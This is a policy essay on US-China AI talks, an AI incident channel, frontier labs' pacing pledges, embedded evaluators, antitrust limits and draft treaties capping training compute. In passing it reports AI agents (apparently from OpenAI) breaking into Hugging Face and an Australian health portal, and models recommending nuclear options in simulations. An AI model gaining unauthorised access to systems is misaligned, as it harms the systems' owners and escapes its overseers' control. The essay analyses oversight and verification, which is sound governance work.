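American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and no second round followed before President Biden left office. On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, War on the Rocks, 2026). This commitment was useful common ground but weak evidence of restraint, because leaders who meant to race on AI would also want to keep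 the decision to launch nuclear weapons for themselves.

The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with helping to make dialogue on AI more pragmatic. Four months later, it had produced little, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that talks planned for mid-September would be the first official ones of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the American side proposed a mechanism for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the AI talks on 21 September as part of wider consultations on trade.

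Expectations for the Washington summit were low. On 24 September Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The next day the White House announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel and promised another exchange by November, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

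Washington and Beijing described the September results in similar terms. Their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks (September) | A new dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | The two countries can continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
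| Human control (November) | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | AI always under human control, with no mention of military use |
| Guardrails (November) | "Joint guardrails" to come | No mention |

The Chinese entries for November come from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which has one sentence about AI.

The promised November exchange may have amounted to no more than a discussion of AI between the two leaders in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The leaders discussed AI in an hour-long meeting that also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan. Bessent later said that the dialogue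 had begun. Neither his account of the summit nor Xinhua's mentions a separate session for AI officials, so it is unclear whether anyone compared testing methods.

Bessent gave the fullest account of what the leaders agreed on military AI in a television interview on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would require an officer to approve each target that a missile-defence system selects, while under the second, which covers only the launch of major operations, software could choose targets throughout a war that a human had started.

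Both rules would be hard to check. An outside observer cannot see who approved a strike, and an officer who accepts every recommendation within seconds is only nominally involved. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

The guardrails were even less definite. On 20 November Trump said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would cover, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. So Trump had announced an intention to agree guardrails, but the two leaders had not agreed even minimum ones in any form that others could examine.

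It was still a change from September. Trump was under pressure at home from a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He may also see no conflict between a deal and his rejection of "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen a day earlier, since a deal between two presidents doesn't require an international body. Reuters expects him to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

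### What an incident channel needs

The channel is the most concrete result of these talks, but it is useful only if officials know when to use it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not say in September which incidents the channel would cover.

Experts who spoke to VOA proposed different definitions. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

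The choice of definition would affect which incidents count. The July break-in at Hugging Face meets Triolo's definition, but perhaps not Chan's. An OpenAI agent also breached a health data portal belonging to the government of a third country, Australia. War on the Rocks describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. A definition based on break-ins would exclude that incident, although it may have been the most dangerous of the three.

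The two governments also need a threshold for reporting incidents. If it is too low, staff will spend their time on routine hacking attempts and may overlook a serious alert. With too high a threshold, a government may say nothing while it works out whether an incident qualifies. They could use several levels, with technical staff exchanging notes on minor incidents and a fixed deadline for reporting serious ones. Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems.

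A government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it, and the companies may not know either. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government would have known about the attack a week before the US government could explain it. The channel should therefore also let a victim ask whether an attack came from the other country's AI. Governments can answer only if domestic rules require companies to keep records of what their agents do and report serious incidents within hours or days.

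The messages also need people to answer them, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff in either existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The two armed forces already work in a similar way at sea. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes meetings in Hawaii in May and Shanghai in November, where officers reviewed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. A separate group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

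Those military talks also show how fragile such arrangements can be. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A channel that closes whenever relations worsen will be unavailable when the two countries need it most. The nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 were more durable. They were still running in 2013, when the two governments extended their work to cyber crises.

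Triolo thinks the AI channel could stay useful during tension if both sides protect sensitive information. That will be hard, because a good warning about a rogue agent includes how it got in, which could help someone else break in. The two sides could agree in advance that an alert should list the affected systems and ways to block the agent, but leave out how the model works.

Agreeing to open a channel is weak evidence of a government's intentions, since a government that meant to race could also agree and give up almost nothing. Reporting an embarrassing accident is stronger evidence. The reporting government admits that it lost control of a system and may reveal how capable that system is, so a government that meant to race would have more reason to keep quiet. The recipient can also compare some reports with what it has found on its own networks. A few years of prompt and accurate reports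 would be better evidence than any number of joint statements, though a government could still report its minor accidents and hide the worst ones.

### The case for confidence-building and the case against

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel could help prevent a war that neither country wants, even if they place no limits on AI. She points to research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, tended to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. AI that analyses intelligence or gives early warning could also report a threat that does not exist.

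This case does not require much trust. A government that wants to win the AI race still has good reason to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and to believe that its rival wants the same. Cooperation on accidents is therefore weak evidence of whether either country would accept limits on its AI. Lonergan concedes that states can easily abandon voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. She thinks even a breakdown can be useful, because a sudden change in a state's usual behaviour gives others early warning.

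David Sacks, a leading adviser to Trump on AI, opposes going any further. He said on Fox News in September that China had already rejected slowing down. He argued that, unlike in the Cold War, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" Chinese promises, so an agreement would "hand the whole ball game to China".

Verification exists for parties that do not trust each other, so a lack of trust is not a good reason to reject it. Reagan's motto for dealing with the Soviet Union was "trust, but verify", and his negotiators stationed inspectors outside a missile factory because Soviet promises were not enough. Sacks's objection therefore depends on his claim that nobody can verify an AI agreement.

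Sacks is partly right, because nobody can yet verify rules on data-centre computation, although inspectors could start counting chips much sooner than that. But the Cold War comparison supports him less than he suggests. The United States could not verify limits on Soviet missiles in 1950 either, so it built satellites and later negotiated inspections.

His objection is strongest against signing a strict limit now, especially for someone who believes that undetected cheating could decide the contest. It is much weaker against the incident channel, which gives China no technology and limits nothing. If the main obstacle to an agreement is that nobody can verify compliance, the government should be funding research on verification.

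Some evidence supports his claim about China's position. Trump said in September that Beijing also wanted to leave AI where it was, and Chinese officials have talked much more about dialogue than about slowing down. But no American government has offered China a verifiable mutual limit and had it refused, so it is hard to know what China would do.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi only had to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries". They have now largely done that, though their officials may or may not use the space.

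### How Chinese officials and scholars see it

Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should strengthen their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. Others in China were more suspicious. In an essay that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep American chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry responded by warning about fearmongering and vicious competition, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

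China's security services also see American AI itself as a threat. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, wrote that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could help attackers exploit weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure. He also counted AI among the dangers to the country's political and ideological security. American officials worry about loss of control and cyberattacks too, but they are unlikely to help the Communist Party protect its ideology. Talks about AI risk could stall if the two sides have different risks in mind.

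Before the September summit, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies. This may be an excuse for delay, but it is also a request that the United States show its sincerity by giving something up. A federal law that let officials block dangerous American models would slow the companies that Washington relies on to stay ahead, so a government determined to race would be unlikely to pass one. China could also read the law and watch how officials enforced it. A comparable Chinese step might be to let foreign evaluators test China's leading models before release.

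Some of the friendliness in 2026 depended on the two presidents personally. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also quotes George Chen, a consultant, who suggests starting with something easy such as farm trade because early results could build mutual trust. This resembles Osgood's small steps. But a farm deal would reveal little about China's plans for AI, because China would buy American soybeans even if it meant to race for superintelligence. Friendliness that depends on the two presidents also can't outlast Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

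### Chip controls as a signal

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November on remote access to advanced chips also covers overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times (2026). Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

An American government that wanted mutual restraint might impose the rule as insurance in case talks failed, while one that wanted to win the race would impose it to get further ahead. Suppose Chinese officials are 75% confident that Washington wants restraint. If they think a restraint-minded government would issue such a rule 70% of the time and a racing one 90% of the time, their confidence falls only to 70%, still above the two-thirds they need to hold back from racing. If they think a restraint-minded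 government would issue it just half the time, their confidence falls to 62.5% and they race. The same rule can therefore do little harm or wreck the relationship, depending on how Chinese officials interpret it.

Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent has said much the same, though more favourably. He wants American companies to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and insists that the understanding on military AI has nothing to do with competition. A country can sincerely want both a lead and mutual restraint. But a limit agreed while the United States is ahead might make the American lead permanent, which is a problem for China.

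Mixed messages make the policy harder to interpret. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but added that China would then make its own. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) said in July that further curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If so, the controls would also make a later agreement harder to verify, since foreign inspectors know less about chips that China designs and makes itself.

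Controls can also help produce an agreement. They slow a rival that might otherwise feel no need to negotiate, and they give Washington something to offer. Easing them in return for inspections would be a credible signal of American intentions, because a government bent on winning would be reluctant to supply its rival with better chips. The offer would lose much of its value once Chinese chips were good enough. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, but he also reports few Chinese orders for the H200, which suggests that Beijing already values independence more than access to American chips.

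### Whether trust has to come first

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of catching a cheat from 50% to 80% cut the required confidence in the other side's compliance from two-thirds to about 22%. American officials who thought China had a 50% chance of complying would need a convincing concession before signing with the weaker checks, but could sign immediately with the better ones. On these numbers, an agreement with good verification does not require years of trust-building first, though trust-building matters more if the checks are poor.

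Trust-building still helps, because the engineers who would have to examine monitoring equipment together will probably work faster if they already know each other from an incident channel. Officials who have handled several false alarms together may also be slower to treat an unexplained reading as proof of cheating.

Building trust causes delay if governments wait for good relations before they fund verification equipment. Lonergan warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. More than two years passed between the Geneva talks and the next official talks devoted to AI, and the September summit produced a channel whose rules nobody has published. At that pace, building trust before starting the engineering could easily take longer than the time available.

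The two can also be combined. American and Chinese engineers could build a small test data centre in a third country, fill it with ordinary chips that hold no secrets, and try to cheat each other's monitoring devices. Neither government would expose its own models or military sites, so the step would be small enough to meet Osgood's standard. Joining would be a weak signal at first, because a government planning to race could join just to learn how to evade the monitors. But the engineers would find out which devices work, and a government that later let those devices into its own data centres would send a much stronger signal.

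## Cooperation and trust between AI companies

Governments would sign an agreement on frontier AI, but private companies build most of the systems it would limit, and they race one another as well as foreign rivals. Amodei thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that pauses development for a few months could lose its lead. Companies therefore face a similar trust dilemma to states, though they have ways to resolve it that states lack.

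### How firms differ from states

Governments can enforce rules on AI companies, but no court can punish China or the United States for breaking an agreement. If Congress made every frontier developer wait 60 days before using a new model for research, a court could punish any company that did not wait, so the others would have less need to trust it.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

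People also move between AI companies far more easily than between rival countries' weapons laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that some recruits praise a practice just to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence at the same time, which pushes others to race too. Recruits presumably bring technical methods as well as safety habits.

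Investors mostly push for speed. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But when Anthropic, which had recently gone public, announced a delay to its next model on 30 November, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, citing Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always react badly to caution.

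### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Four correspond to payoffs in the trust dilemma described earlier, and the fifth to confidence that the other side will hold back.

| Condition | What it means for a company | In the trust dilemma |
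|---|---|---|
| High trust | It expects others to cooperate | Higher confidence |
| Shared upside | It gains more if everyone cooperates | The 4 for shared restraint rises |
| Low exposure | It loses less if it cooperates alone | The 0 for lone restraint rises |
| Low advantage | It gains less by exploiting others' restraint | The 3 for racing alone falls |
| Shared downside | It does worse if nobody cooperates | The 2 for a mutual race falls |

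In that example, a one-point change in any of the four payoffs lowers the required confidence from two-thirds to a half. Companies that cannot yet trust each other could therefore start by changing the payoffs, for example by sharing the cost of safety research.

Since 2019, the conditions for cooperation have moved in different directions. The shared downside now looks larger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urges every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and fears that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. But the advantage from racing has also grown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) cites a report that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Exposure is also high. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October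 and 18 November, and Anthropic then announced that it was holding back new releases.

### What the companies have promised

The commitments of 2026 differ in what outsiders can check and in what a company would suffer for breaking them.

| Commitment | What it promises | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February) | Risk reports and safety roadmaps | Anthropic and reviewers it invites | Bad publicity, possibly state penalties |
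| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July) | Nothing; signers ask Washington for help | Nobody | Nothing |
| OpenAI's training pause (September) | No restart until safeguards improve | OpenAI | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators (September) | Employee-like access for outsiders | The evaluators themselves | A critical public report |
| White House accord (September) | Four layers of controls and audits | An auditor chosen by each company | No stated penalty |
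| Anthropic's delays (November) | Six weeks before training its next model, and 14 days before a new model helps build another | Evaluators, if they see the records | A critical public report |

Anthropic used to promise in its policy that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Askell and colleagues' terms, Anthropic had decided that its exposure was too high. Rivals learned that a company could drop even a prominent pledge once it became a competitive disadvantage.

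OpenAI's pauses were reactions to accidents. After the July attack, it paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In September, it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

In their letter, the employees asked for the ability to slow down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of the signatories "don't want a pause". OpenAI responded that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

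Six weeks later Amodei argued that the time had come. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself only to this step. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

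Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised similar access for evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need a general slowdown and noted that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

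By November, Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build its successor. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, and safety research is exempt. If a company finished a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capabilities research about 12% of the time, and a 90-day wait would do so 75% of the time. Anthropic also says it has moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

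These delays are small compared with the recent acceleration. In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still achieve in a year what used to take 92 weeks.

### The White House accord

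President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company that signed promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

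Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the agreement does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. Two companies could both pass audits that examined quite different things. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards.

At a meeting on 3 December the companies and the administration set dates, as CNA (2026) reports:

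- By 31 December 2026, each company is to have its internal team and external auditor, and announce how it will introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The deadlines make the accord easier to check because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. Outsiders can learn much less from them about whether the controls work, and the White House statement includes no penalty for missing a deadline.

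An earlier set of White House pledges had mixed results. Starting in July 2023, companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models' security and share information. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some said they would (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, 2024). By then, companies had made more progress on security testing than on publicly reporting what their models could do, though FedScoop says the pledges may not have caused that progress.

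### What competition law allows

A joint slowdown could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing or a bare promise to produce less, without considering their benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) that a court might put a pacing agreement in the first group. A safety motive would probably not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

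Companies that promise to "collectively slow capability development" take a much bigger legal risk than companies that jointly fund safety research and each set their own timetable. A federal law on joint research partly protects the second kind of agreement. But that kind of agreement gives no assurance that rivals will slow down too, which is what a company in a trust dilemma most needs.

Amodei's first step avoids the problem because companies can invite evaluators without an agreement between them. He wants government mediation or waivers from competition law for the second step. Congress could also order every company to slow down, and the companies would then not need to agree among themselves.

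*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out four arrangements for models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause together, hire the same auditor and all pause if any of their models fails, or pause because the law requires it. So far, companies have mostly tried the first. The second and third give more assurance but carry more legal risk, so companies may need government help before they can cooperate much more deeply.

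Competition law also protects people outside the group. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would suit large companies like Anthropic and crush new ones that could not afford to comply. An exemption limited to the largest training runs would reduce that danger, since few start-ups can pay for them. Large companies would still have a strong interest in where regulators set the threshold.

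### What an evaluator inside a company can confirm

Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. To check the 14-day wait, they could compare the date training finished with usage logs showing when anyone first used the model for capabilities research. They could also compare Anthropic's public account of its safety tests with the original results, or ask staff whether a report had left out an incident.

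It is much harder to confirm that something did not happen than that it did. A company could run a secret project on rented computers that its evaluators never see, so the evaluators would also need a reliable account of all the chips it uses. Anthropic does not let evaluators see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. It worries that details of its architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. But those details might explain why a model has suddenly become more capable.

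Access also isn't enough to determine whether a model is safe. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule that companies must create less than 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. Twelve months at 1% would add up to about 11%, and nobody can yet measure such a risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%. Evaluators can far more reliably check that a company waited 14 days.

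Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". If the six could read a random tenth of the internal records, they would have a 10% chance of finding a violation that left a trace in one record. The chance would rise to 34% with traces in four records, just above the one-third that deterred cheating in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and to 65% with traces in ten. A small team may therefore deter a large violation involving many people but miss a small one.

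### What independence requires

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

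On the day the deal was announced, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for an evaluator to be independent. They said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. A large consulting firm may find the condition on other business hard to meet.

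METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics still question its independence. The American Conservative points out that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These connections do not show that METR's findings are biased, and its report on Anthropic's acceleration was not flattering. But a rival company, and especially a foreign government, might want an evaluator without them.

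Evaluators also need to be free to publish. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could release. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with less access, still needs approval to publish.

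Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" from the November report and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster, but a company's rivals will find this argument convincing only if they trust the people who saw the full version. Missile inspectors at Votkinsk faced the same tradeoff between verification and secrecy.

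Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments station inside large banks. These supervisors work for the state, and banks can't dismiss them or ignore their orders. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, who have no legal power to stop a training run. An evaluator appointed by a public body and paid from a levy on the whole industry would be closer to a bank supervisor, and could use the same tests at every company.

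### Practice for a treaty, or a replacement for one

Anthropic and METR have had to settle which files an outsider may read, who may redact a report and how to object to a redaction. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR's team also works apart from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. International inspectors would need similar rules, and treaty negotiators could start from ones already tried. The 14-day wait is a good model for a treaty rule because it refers to dates and logs.

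But the experience with METR does not cover the hardest part of a treaty, which is inspection by a rival country. METR works in California under contracts with a company that invited it. Chinese inspectors would arrive with far less goodwill, and American officials would worry much more about what information they took home. The accord is even less useful to negotiators, since "robust internal controls" could describe almost anything.

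Pledges could also weaken the case for a law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A president who dislikes regulation can cite the accord and say the companies are handling the problem. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that the man proposing to set the pace runs the company currently in the lead.

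Not all the companies use their pledges this way. Amodei has asked for a law covering companies unwilling to cooperate, and the accord itself allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Others think such a law would be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

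The pledges seem most useful as trials with an end date. If the companies meet the December and January deadlines, Congress could turn the parts that work into law. If they miss the deadlines and nothing happens, that will be good evidence that voluntary rules are not enough.

### An American agreement without Chinese firms

Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most, according to Freedom Bunker. An agreement among American companies alone could delay a dangerous capability by no more than that lead, because Chinese developers would then reach it themselves. Amodei hopes that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two", so by his own estimate China would probably have to slow down as well.

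He wants to keep chip export controls partly because a longer lead would allow a longer delay. China might also slow down somewhat without meaning to. The Associated Press reports that Washington accuses Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. If that is true, they would have less to copy when American companies released fewer models. Neither effect is certain enough to rely on.

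An agreement among American AI companies could collapse well before China caught up. American businesses already use cheap Chinese models, and more might do so if American models stopped improving. If one Chinese company came close, an American company could use that as a reason to speed up, and the others could then cite that American company's decision as a reason to do the same.

Chinese firms have sometimes made the same promises as American ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. But nobody was assigned to check whether they kept that promise.

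A law that slowed American companies could let them speed up again if Chinese models came within, say, three months of theirs. This would reduce their risk of being overtaken and make the limit easier to accept. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American evaluators could measure part of the gap without visiting China. They would not see models that Chinese companies kept private, and a company preparing to overtake its rivals in secret would have good reason to stop publishing.

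## What the proposed treaties would require

Several groups have drafted treaties that would bind the United States and China, and eventually the rest of the world, because American companies cannot slow down for long unless Chinese ones do too. The groups disagree about whether to ban the largest training runs, audit them or move them into a joint international project.

The strictest proposed treaty is MIRI's November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and adds its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. One of the plans it reviews, by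 Tolga Bilge, includes a joint laboratory.

| Proposal | Aim | Rule for large training runs | Main institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Prevent superintelligence, perhaps for decades | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, permission needed above 10²² | A council of the United States and China |
| If Anyone Builds It | The same | The same limits | A 15-country council |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Let development continue while its risks are acceptable | Audits above a compute threshold, and a pause if the risks are unacceptable | A network of AI safety institutes |
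| Bilge's treaty | Pool the most advanced work | Joint laboratory only above 10²³ FLOP, ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ | The joint laboratory |

### MIRI's limits on training, chips and research

MIRI wants to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, and to stop development before AI can automate AI research. Its proposed agreement defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the agreement limits things that inspectors can measure. It treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

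Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The run described earlier, with 10,000 chips for 90 days, would be about 30 times the limit. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because it expects training methods to improve before any agreement takes effect. People could keep using existing models, but post-training (further training of a finished model) could not exceed 10²³ FLOP. Developers have published the weights of many powerful models and cannot recall them, so MIRI wants at least to prevent large modifications.

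Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, while smaller runs would not. The developer would submit its training code and give the agreement's technical staff supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to check that the run used only techniques on an approved list, and approve it in writing. Even a French company training a modest language model would need both countries' approval. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

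The agreement also covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Private owners could keep these chips, but only in declared facilities under continuous monitoring. Each government would have 120 days to find the chips, move them if necessary and register their location, type and serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction.

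The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic by MIRI's own estimates. MIRI expects governments to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but to take until the second year to register clusters of about 16.

MIRI leaves smaller groups of chips unmonitored because 16 chips, running at a speed it calls realistic but optimistic, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But at the same speed, 16 chips would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit for post-training in 73 days, so someone could illegally modify a powerful published model on unmonitored hardware.

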